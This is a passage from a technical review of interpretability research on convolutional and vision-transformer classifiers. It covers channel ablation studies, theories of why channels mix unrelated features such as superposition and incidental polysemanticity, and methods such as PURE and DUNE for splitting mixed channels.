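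The weights also suggest how the network might separate grass from green. When Fong and Vedaldi subtracted the weights for "green" from those for "grass", the other concepts closest to the result were earth, path, brown and sand. The similarities were low, at most 0.22 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, but the concepts are plausibly related to ground. The experiment shows what one can read from the layer with labelled examples, but not that the classifier itself uses these mixtures.

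### Removing channels

Ablation directly tests how much a network depends on a channel by setting that channel to zero for every image and measuring the loss of accuracy. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) used ablation to test whether channels that respond mainly to one class are especially important. Its measure of class selectivity has the same formula as CCMAS, the comparison of average activations that Gale and colleagues also used, applied to the class that activates the channel most.

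Selective channels were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

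Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well depend less on single channels. Networks trained on partly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as more channels were removed. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood channel removal better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues warned that explanations based on highly selective units may be misleading.

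In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test but also recorded accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a channel that responds to beds hardly changed overall accuracy but made the network much worse at recognising bedrooms and youth hostels. Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the fifth-layer channels, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

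Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. They ranked the channels by their importance to a class on the training images, then measured the damage on new images. The four most important channels for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ski-resort figures in the table come from a test of telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

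| Channels removed | Effect on particular classes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet: the bed channel | Youth hostel down 23 points, bedroom down 15 | 50.6% to 50.4% |
| VGG-16: the 4 most important for "ski resort" | Ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0% | Not reported |
| VGG-16: the 20 most important for "ski resort" | Ski resort from 81.4% to 53.5% | 53.3% to 52.6% |
| VGG-16: the other 492 | Ski resort from 81.4% to 77.7% | 53.3% to 2.1% |

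The pattern held for other classes. Across all 365, removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%. Keeping those 20 and removing all the others instead lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because overall accuracy barely reflects damage to a single class. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a channel that lowers every class's accuracy by 1 point would reduce overall accuracy about 12 times as much as removing one that lowers a single class's accuracy by 30 points, although the second channel is far more important to its class. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a channel's selectivity poorly predicts how much its removal lowers overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest loss in any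 one class.

They also tested whether removing any direction would do similar harm. They rotated the layer randomly, set one of the new axes to zero and rotated it back. Removing real channels caused larger losses in particular classes than removing these random directions, which agrees with the rotation experiment. Batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random channels during training, both made the damage less concentrated. The effects may therefore be larger in a plain AlexNet than in networks trained with either method.

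None of this shows what a channel responds to. If removing a channel hurts recognition of several unrelated classes, the channel may be mixed, or it may respond to something the classes share. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing one channel mainly hurt recognition of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". The images that activate this channel most suggest that the shared cue is trade signs on a white background. Removing a grass channel, for example, could also hurt recognition of cows, sheep and lawnmowers. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, so their findings may not apply to channels that respond to a shared feature.

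### One weight and 25 relations

Mixed channels also make it harder to explain how a network computes its answer. Researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. If an earlier channel detects wheels and a later one detects cars, a positive weight between them is easy to interpret, because wheels are evidence for a car.

Now suppose that the earlier channel responds to cat faces and car fronts, and the later one to pets and traffic. The same positive weight makes both cats and cars count as evidence for both pets and traffic. Only two of these four relations make sense, but the weight alone does not show which ones the network relies on. Olah and colleagues point out that with five meanings on each side, one connection represents 25 relations that cannot be considered individually. A chain through three such channels would have 125 possible combinations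 of meanings.

The network can still separate the meanings by combining channels. Black and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later car neuron can be set to respond only when both are active, which points to a car wheel because both neurons respond to it. But understanding the weight from either neuron to the car neuron requires looking at both neurons and the car neuron's threshold.

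By contrast, once someone has identified a background-tracking map as a grass channel, each of its weights has a single reading, which concerns grass. The same is largely true of a multifaceted channel, if the later layers treat its varied inputs as one thing. It therefore helps to find out why a channel's top images look unrelated before tracing its connections.

### Directions can be mixed too

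Olah and colleagues define features as directions, so tracing better directions might avoid the problem of mixed channels. Black and colleagues object that directions can also be polysemantic. A layer with two channels can have only two mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores three features, at least two of their directions are not perpendicular, so an input with one of those two features also produces some activation along the other's direction.

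Their second objection is that the effect of a direction can change with its strength. Suppose an activation $a$ feeds two later units, which compute $\max(0,a)$ and $\max(0,a-2)$. Their outputs are 1 and 0 when $a$ is 1, and 4 and 2 when $a$ is 4. Increasing $a$ keeps the direction in the first layer the same but changes the direction in the next layer, because the second unit switches on. In one of their experiments, scaling up the activations for a photograph of a cougar made InceptionV1 classify it as a cheetah.

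Black and colleagues propose dividing activation space into polytopes instead. A polytope is a region throughout which each later rectifier stays either on or off. Within it, the rest of the network up to the label scores reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant, so a direction keeps the same effect at any strength. Nearby polytopes usually have similar effects, and they suggest treating a group of them as a feature.

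The evidence for this proposal is mixed. Most clusters of InceptionV1 activations showed one theme, such as a kind of animal. Polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. But the researchers had expected the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense, and scaling up the activations often changed it where there were few boundaries.

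There are also good replies to the objections against directions. Rectifiers can suppress the weak activations that overlapping directions cause, and the scaling experiments pushed activations well outside their usual range. Black and colleagues accept the second point, but argue that a theory of directions should specify where that range ends. Their own results also partly support using directions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activations as sums of a few recurring patterns, and found largely monosemantic directions in the language model GPT-2, even though its single neurons seemed highly mixed. They also found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1 with the same method.

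Polytopes are also hard to work with, since their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues say they are not sure whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

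## Theories of why channels mix unrelated features

The main theory of mixed channels began with a channel that detects cars in the layer mixed4c of InceptionV1. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves channels. Later work with small artificial networks has shown that mixing can save space, but can also arise by chance when there is space to spare. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a real classifier comes from each cause.

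### A car signal spread over dog channels

The car channel in mixed4c combines detectors for car parts from the layers below. It responds when there are wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer could also have had a pure car channel, but it doesn't.

Olah and colleagues point out that one channel had already separated cars from dogs before the network combined them, so the mixing doesn't seem to result from difficulty telling the two apart. They suggest that mixing leaves more channels free for important tasks, such as distinguishing the hundred or so kinds of dog in ImageNet. Later layers can still detect which of the two is present, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

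The circuit is good evidence that these dog channels do not respond to a feature that cars and dogs share, because the car signal reaches them through a channel for cars. It is weaker evidence that the network was short of channels, since the same weights could have arisen by chance. Olah and colleagues do not report how accurately later layers recover the car signal. The same process could explain the cat-and-car channel 4e:55, but they do not trace its weights.

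### Four features in three channels

An invented example shows how later layers could separate the signals. Three channels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each respond to one breed of dog with an activation of 1. A car sets all three to 0.5. A unit in the next layer detects cars by computing

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-1)$$

where ReLU is the rectifier. Another unit detects breed A by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$.

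| In view | $a$, $b$, $c$ | Car reading | Breed A reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Breeds A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Breed A and a car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The readings are correct whenever only one of the four things is in view. Two breeds together produce a false car reading, twice as high as the reading for a real car. This error matters more when breeds appear together more often. If each of the four things appears at 1% of positions, independently of the others, there are about 3 false cars for every 100 real ones. If each appears at 20% of positions, there are about 42 for every 100.

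The top images for each channel would show only one breed of dog, unless some photographs had a dog and a car in the same place. A viewer would wrongly call all three channels monosemantic. Cars would appear only among the weaker responses, where La Rosa and colleagues often found that a real channel's theme changes.

Ablation could reveal the mixture. If $a$ is set to zero, a car gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so removing what looked like a dog channel would make the car unit miss every car. A real network might spread the signal over more channels, in which case removing any one of them would do less damage.

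### The toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied when training produces such arrangements. They generated artificial data, so they knew every feature. An input is a list of $n$ feature values, $x$. Each value is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

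$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When all features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the rectifier, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

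The rectifier matters because it can remove interference, which is the false signal that one feature causes in the reading of another. If only feature $i$ is active, with a value of 1, the loss is

$$I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The first term is small if the network represents feature $i$ well. The second is the interference, which is zero for any feature $j$ that points away from $i$. A slightly negative $b_j$ also removes the interference from small positive overlaps.

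A calculation for two equally important features and one hidden number shows why sparsity matters. Let $p=1-S$ be the probability that a feature is active. If the network drops one feature and always outputs that feature's average, the expected loss is $p/3-p^2/4$. If it stores both features in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is $p^2/3$. Sharing the hidden number is therefore better than dropping a feature if $p$ is below 4/7 (about 57%). At $p=0.05$, sharing reduces the loss from 0.0160 to 0.0008.

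Importance matters less as features become rarer. At $p=0.5$, sharing is better only if the second feature is at least two thirds as important as the first. At $p=0.05$, the second feature needs to be only about 3% as important.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version where all features are equally important and finds that the network may still drop some features even when the directions of the others overlap.

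The number of features active at once limits what a layer can hold more than the total number of features does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result by Garg and colleagues on how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear calculation to recover every feature. The required width grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number. Doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many channels, whereas squaring the total only doubles the requirement. This kind of storage therefore suits positions in a photograph that show few of the possible features.

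### Which features share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if it has a dimension to itself, 1/2 if it shares one equally with another feature, and 0 if the network does not represent it. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the three-channel example, each breed has a capacity of 0.80 and the car has 0.43, for a total of 2.83 out of a possible 3.

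Their toy model has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than features. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. For independent features, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i\big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2-v_i\big)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

where $k$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. The second sum is the cost of overlap. For sparse features $k$ is large, so representing each feature well matters more than avoiding overlap. The best allocation for $k>3$ is

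$$C_i=\frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda}-\frac{2}{k-3}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The number $\lambda$ acts as a price for capacity, set so that the total equals the number of dimensions. Features with an importance above $\lambda$ get a full dimension, those in a middle range share, and the rest get nothing. The table gives the middle range for features whose values are spread evenly around zero when active.

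| How often each feature is active | Kurtosis | Importance of the features that share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of inputs | 3 | None share |
| 10% of inputs | 18 | From 12% to 100% of $\lambda$ |
| 1% of inputs | 180 | From 1% to 100% of $\lambda$ |

A feature that is active in 10% of inputs and has half the importance $\lambda$ would get 0.43 of a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern when they replaced the squares with rectifiers.

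This refines the theory of superposition by explaining why a layer can contain both clean and mixed channels. It also suggests that features for common scenery are less likely to share a channel than features for rare objects, because scenery features are active at more positions. Nobody appears to have tested this inference from the toy model on a classifier.

A network's design also affects how many meanings a channel has. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, features often form small groups that do not interfere with one another, so with suitable axes each neuron would have only a few meanings. In the squared model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, and each neuron mixes many of them.

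### Mixing by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that mixing can result from the random weights at the start of training, as well as from a shortage of channels. They call this kind of mixing incidental. Their research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the example of a neuron that happens to correlate slightly with both dogs and aeroplanes at first. Training strengthens whichever correlations are useful. If something also favours using few neurons per feature, the neuron with the strongest initial correlation tends to become the one that represents the feature, and the same neuron can come to represent two features.

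They tested this in a network like the toy model above, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features. A penalty on activations pushed each feature towards a single neuron. With $m$ neurons, two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting out most strongly correlated with the same one. In half of these cases the correlations have opposite signs, and the neuron can keep both features, using positive values for one and negative values for the other. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of mixed neurons is

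$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 mixed neurons out of 256, but only 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths agreed well with it.

Neither this mechanism nor the opposite pairs in the model of Elhage and colleagues can apply unchanged to a channel measured after a rectifier, because such a channel has no negative values. Cats and cars both raise the activation of 4e:55, so later layers must separate them another way, perhaps by using other channels, as in the three-channel example. The report suggests that two features could also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context.

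Two other assumptions make mixing easier in this experiment. The first is that the network never receives two features at once, so a shared neuron causes no confusion. Lecomte's team accepted that the result probably depends on this, but considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The second is the penalty on activations, which is uncommon in practice, although the team suggested that rectifiers might have a similar effect.

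### What should happen in wider networks

The theories differ most clearly in what they predict for wider networks. If a shortage of channels is the only cause, mixing should disappear once a layer has as many channels as useful features. Incidental mixing should decline much more slowly and persist until the number of channels is roughly the square of the number of features. If the cause is a rotation of otherwise separate directions, as in the earlier example of grass and dogs, extra channels would not necessarily reduce mixing.

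*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a test with 512 artificial features. Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, and in the largest ones the number kept rising after the loss had stopped improving much. This supports the idea that a shortage of neurons causes mixing, but many neurons became monosemantic in networks with fewer neurons than features.

Networks that began training with negative biases (the constants added before the rectifier) ended up more monosemantic than those that began with biases averaging zero. Above 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks also performed better. The others had enough neurons for a better solution, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain why they settled on a mixed one.

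A related test changed the connections instead of the starting point. According to Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On artificial logic tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where many features had shared a neuron. Splitting also made convolutional networks more accurate. This would be expected if interference had been harmful, but it does not by itself show that their channels became less mixed.

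For ordinary classifiers, the closest evidence is Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that larger networks were no easier for people to interpret. This does not refute either theory, because a larger network may also learn more features, and viewers can do well on a mixed channel. Nobody knows how many features a real classifier learns, so the width at which the shortage should end is also unknown.

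### Why training can produce a map for grass

A background-tracking map may respond to only one thing, so it does not require any of these explanations. Training favours cues that help predict the labels, and a cue that many labels share can be especially useful.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common labels. Grass appears in half the photographs for 200 of them, such as cows and lawnmowers, and in 2.5% of the photographs for the rest. A photograph with grass then has an 83% chance of belonging to one of the 200, compared with 20% for a photograph chosen at random. If the network had no other information, a perfect grass detector could reduce the average cross-entropy loss by 0.135. A perfect detector for one of the 1,000 labels would reduce it by only 0.008, because so few photographs have that label.

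Scenery helps less once the network can recognise the objects themselves, because grass is then useful only when an object's shape is ambiguous. Scenery should therefore be most useful early in training. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a detector for snowy mountains appeared early, although they did not test this explanation.

Under the capacity theory, a cue that predicts many labels is important and may get its own channel. But a background cue such as grass also tends to appear with particular objects, which can affect whether the network keeps the features for grass and those objects separate.

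### Features that occur together

In their simplest experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on independent features. In others, they used pairs of features that were always active together. The network gave the features in a pair perpendicular directions if there was room, and placed them side by side if there was less. When space was tighter still, it could merge them into a single feature, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and lose the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

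This theory suggests that a classifier would have two kinds of mixed channel. The first combines things that rarely appear in the same image, such as cats and cars, because they would rarely interfere with each other. Its top images would fall into separate groups. The known examples fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for the theory because most pairs of unrelated things would fit it too.

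The second kind combines things that usually appear together, such as cows and grass. Such a merged feature would activate at 1.41 for a cow on grass and 0.71 for either alone. All of its top images would show both, and a viewer could reasonably call it a cow channel or a grass channel.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that overlap between features that occur together can be useful. Suppose the directions for cows and grass overlap by 0.3. A cow feature with a value of 1 then adds 0.3 to the reading for grass. If cows usually stand on grass, this addition is right more often than wrong. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts. The resulting directions formed clusters of related words and circular arrangements, which were more common with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.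 They conclude that the usual account, in which overlap only causes interference, is incomplete for realistic data. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for objects and backgrounds in a convolutional classifier.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes account of how often features meet. They define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

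$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations when they are. For example, suppose cats and cars have an overlap of 0.5 but appear together in only one image in 10,000, while cows and grass have an overlap of 0.1 and appear together in one in 100. If $M_{ij}$ is 1 for both pairs, the effective interference is 20 times as large for cows and grass. The measure does not show whether the interaction helps or harms the network. Costa and Tolooshams tested it on sparse autoencoders, mainly for a language model, and found that some designs reduced overlap selectively between features that were active together.

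*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives mixing in sparse autoencoders from how often features occur together, not how strongly they are correlated. If grass appears in 30% of photographs and sky in 50%, and they are independent, both appear in 15%. Two rare objects that always appear together are perfectly correlated, but may both be present in only 0.1%. If the result carried over to the channels of a classifier, common kinds of scenery would be likely to merge even without any correlation. This is one possible explanation for the feature in Chiaburu and colleagues' data that responded to both grass and sky.

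### How far real classifiers confirm the theories

Demonstrating superposition in the strict sense requires showing that a layer's directions overlap and that one can recover more features from it than it has channels. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of what excites each neuron shows neither. The same list could result from rotated directions or from incidental mixing. They write that the relative contributions of these explanations in a trained model "have not been measured".

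Fong and Vedaldi came close to testing whether a layer can hold more distinct features than it has channels. They used mixtures of channels to look for 682 concepts in a layer of 256 channels. But a mixture may outperform the best single channel and still identify the concept poorly, and many of the concepts are related. The experiment therefore does not establish that the layer holds more than 256 distinct features.

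*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that superposition cannot be measured exactly in real models because the true features are unknown. Researchers have therefore tested a consequence of the theory, which is that if many directions overlap, an attacker could make small changes to many features at once so that their interference adds up to a large error. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, the paper found that changing the amount of superposition changed how easily such attacks succeeded, and that training against attacks changed the amount of superposition.

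The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. According to Shi and colleagues, the same paper found that sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the activations of a ResNet-18 more accurately when the network was harder to attack. Less superposition could explain this, but reconstruction can improve for other reasons. Bereska and colleagues used a different estimate and found that the effective number of features sometimes rises as networks become harder to attack.

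There may also be less mixing to explain than these theories assume. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole set of inputs that excite a neuron as a concept in its own right. On this view, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to the concepts that people have words for. The paper cites Cammarata's (2026) argument that neurons which seem polysemantic often detect one coherent pattern. The car signal in InceptionV1 partly counters this argument, because the weights show that it reaches the channels separately from whatever makes them respond to dogs.

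The InceptionV1 circuit is the most direct evidence of mixing in a real classifier, but it comes from one trained network. A stronger test would be to retrain the same classifier at several widths, each from several random starting points, and trace the car signal in each network. If cars shared channels with dogs in most of the narrow networks but had their own channels in the wide ones, a shortage of channels would be the more likely cause. If the features sharing channels with cars changed with the starting point and some mixing persisted in very wide networks, chance would be more plausible. A change in those features alone would not be enough to favor chance, because several arrangements may use a limited number of channels equally well. Mu and Andreas found that their network confused igloos with clean rooms and three others did not, which fits both explanations.

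## Splitting a mixed channel into its parts

Several methods try to split a channel that responds to both cats and cars into two parts, one for each. They sort the channel's top images into groups and build one part from each group. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a new set of features for the whole layer. Both approaches usually produce parts with more coherent top images. They are less reliable for deciding whether a puzzling channel was mixed, because they can also split a channel that responds to only one thing.

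### Grouping images by what else is active

The least demanding method assumes only that different things in a photograph produce different patterns of activity across a layer. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, applied it to a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, using 130 ImageNet photographs per class. For each channel, the method works as follows:

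1. Take the 100 images with the highest average activation.
2. Describe each image by the average activations of all 2,048 channels in the layer.
3. Merge similar images into groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold.
4. Sort the images again into that number of groups, and drop outliers and any group with fewer than five images.
5. Average the descriptions in each group and scale the result to length 1. This direction is the group's concept vector.

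Channel 35 responded to apples, sports and three images with a net-like pattern, which step 4 removed. An image synthesised for the apple direction showed round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and one for the sports direction showed large green squares like football or baseball pitches. The sports part of the channel may therefore respond to the pitch rather than the players, which would make it a background response within a mixed channel.

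Other channels combined peacocks with vans, or toilet rolls with the faces of one dog breed. A channel that responded to dark backgrounds produced only one group, as expected if it tracks a single feature.

However, the number of groups can depend on the threshold. For another channel, which responded to underwater scenes, the method divided the images into scuba divers and general underwater scenes such as coral when the threshold was between about 14 and 17. Above 17, it produced a single group. O'Mahony and colleagues present this as a useful control over how fine the concepts are, but it means that the user partly decides whether the channel counts as mixed.

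They also asked eight people to find the odd image out in sets drawn from different directions, and all eight were always right. This shows that people can tell the groups apart, but not that the channel treats them differently. A concept vector also describes everything its images have in common, including features that do not activate the channel. If most of the apples were in bowls, the apple direction would also include bowls. The vectors are therefore not strictly parts of the channel, and adding them together does not reproduce it.

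### Grouping images by what caused the response

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, make a stronger assumption, which is that each feature reaches a mixed channel through its own set of earlier channels. They take the 100 images that excite channel $k$ most and estimate how much each channel $i$ in the layer below contributed to the response:

$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

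This multiplies the earlier channel's activation, $A_i$, by the gradient of $A_k$ with respect to it. They then group the images by these contributions.

Comparing contributions instead of activations matters for background. Suppose a grass channel has a weight of 2 on an earlier channel for grass texture and weights of 0 on earlier channels for cows and tractors. A photograph of a cow on grass produces activations of (3, 2, 0) in the three earlier channels, and a photograph of a tractor on grass produces (3, 0, 2). The cosine similarity of these activations is only 0.69. But multiplying the activations by the weights gives contributions of (6, 0, 0) for both photographs, so their similarity is 1 and they fall into the same group.

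Dreyer and colleagues describe a real channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images also contain unrelated objects such as aeroplanes and boats, which made the images less similar when compared by activations than by contributions. Across three ResNets, similarities based on contributions also matched CLIP's similarity scores for the cropped images better than similarities based on activations did.

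The method separated hairy dogs from mazes in one channel, and printed letters from orcas in another. In ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues divided each channel's images into two groups, which made a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 channels clearly more uniform. They infer that most channels are fairly monosemantic, but O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the channels they analysed. The two studies used different networks and different standards, so their results do not establish how common mixing is.

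PURE splits a channel into as many groups as the user requests, so it will divide a channel with one meaning if asked for two. These parts are also only "virtual". PURE can assign a new image to a part, but the part does not exist in the network, so it cannot be used to synthesise an image.

### Rewriting the weights with the help of labels

Hesse and colleagues use class labels to define the groups and turn them into real channels. In their ResNet-50 channel for digital clocks and cauliflower, they compare each earlier channel's average contribution for the two classes. Some earlier channels matter mainly for clocks, some mainly for cauliflower, and the rest for neither in particular. The weights from these three sets are $a$, $b$ and $s$, respectively.

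They then insert an extra layer in which three channels replace the original one. The clock channel keeps $a$ and $s$, the cauliflower channel keeps $b$ and $s$, and a residual channel keeps only $s$. Subtracting the residual corrects for counting $s$ twice:

$$(a+s)+(b+s)-s=a+b+s$$

The original response is therefore unchanged, and so is the network's output.

Hesse and colleagues repeated this for every channel in the layer that met their definition of polysemantic, and measured the parts on new images. A part's activation averaged 114% or 125% of the original on images of its intended class, and −9% or −21% on images of the other class. A part can exceed 100% because it lacks some of the weights that reduced the original response. The residual stayed close to zero.

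This is good evidence that the two classes excite these channels largely through different inputs. But the method can miss distinctions within a class. If a channel responded to both grass and cows' legs, and both appeared mainly in photographs labelled "cow", comparing classes would not separate them. Some separations may also be incomplete. The image synthesised for the clock part still faintly showed cauliflower, possibly because the parts share weights.

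### DUNE: parts that add up to the original

*DUNE* removes the need for labels and for a residual channel. Its main experiment splits the 768 units in the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, where a unit has one activation for each patch of the image. For each unit $u$, the method works as follows:

1. Run a large set of images through the network and keep the strongest activations. The main experiment sampled two positions from each ImageNet training photograph and kept the top 400,000, about 15% of the total.
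2. For each of these activations, calculate how much every unit in the layer below contributed. If $W_{u,j}$ is the weight from earlier unit $j$ and $q_j$ is that unit's activation, the contribution is

$$c_j=W_{u,j}\,q_j$$

3. Scale each list of contributions to length 1, so that it records which units were responsible and not how strong the response was.
4. Group the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for densely packed points. It chooses the number of groups itself and can leave unclear cases out.
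5. Average the lists in each group. The size of entry $j$ in group $c$'s average, $|r_j^{(c)}|$, is earlier unit $j$'s score for that group.
6. Create one part per group and divide each incoming weight among the parts according to the scores.

For step 6, the method looks for the smallest set of groups $S$ whose scores clearly exceed all the others:

$$\rho\,\min_{c\in S}|r_j^{(c)}|>\max_{c'\notin S}|r_j^{(c')}|$$

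The parts in $S$ share the weight equally. If no set qualifies, all the parts share it. The method chooses a margin $\rho$ between 0 and 1 separately for each unit. The next table shows invented scores for a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans, with a weight of 0.6 to divide and $\rho=0.5$.

| Scores for dogs, violins and oceans | Weight given to each part |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.6 |
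| 0.5, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

The shares in every row add up to 0.6. The method divides the unit's constant term in a similar way, so the parts always sum to the original value before the activation function.

Any division of the weights, even a random one, gives parts that add up exactly, so the exact sum does not show that the parts are meaningful. The evidence that they are meaningful comes from tests of what they respond to. The next table compares DUNE with several kinds of sparse autoencoder, each set to produce about eight features per original unit. Coherence is the average similarity among the 100 images that activate a feature most. Predictability is the correlation, times 100, between a feature's activation and the presence of the single concept that best describes it. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the original activations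 that the features reproduce.

| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Classification accuracy | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
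| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

Dividing the weights at random gave a coherence of 35.7, about the same as the original units, so more parts alone do not explain the improvement. But coherence measures similarity in the network's own activations, which favours some methods. Two variants that used each group's average activations as directions scored about 80 but were less predictable than DUNE.

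Three models that accept images also compared sets of nine top images and chose the more coherent one. They chose DUNE's parts in 67% of comparisons and the original units in 43%. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, a relative of the method that Black and colleagues used, scored highest at 78% but reconstructed only 57% of the variation. Even DUNE's predictability corresponds to a correlation of just 0.34, so a single concept still describes most parts poorly.

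Interventions provide further support. In LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, the researchers set to zero all the parts that favoured answering "yes" to questions such as whether the picture contained a cake. This removed the object from 69% of the descriptions and preserved 56% of the other objects mentioned. Pushing the original units far enough to remove the object from 55% of descriptions preserved only 41% of the other objects.

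The results for convolutional networks are much weaker. In ConvNeXtV2, the only one tested, coherence rose from 9.9 to 32.7 but predictability barely changed, from 18.2 to 18.5. A matching-pursuit autoencoder reached 33.0, and the judges ranked DUNE fourth of six. The method has so far handled only fully connected layers and 1 by 1 filters, whereas the 2013 grass map came from a layer with 3 by 3 filters.

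DUNE also splits each unit separately, so parts of different units may duplicate one another. Most parts respond at least weakly to most images, and their values can be negative, which makes them harder to interpret than features that are usually zero.

The number of parts depends on how many activations the method examines, so it cannot be a count of a unit's meanings. Using the strongest 60,000 activations, the method split 673 of the 768 units and produced an average of four parts per unit. The average rose to eight with 400,000 activations.

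### Learning new features for a whole layer

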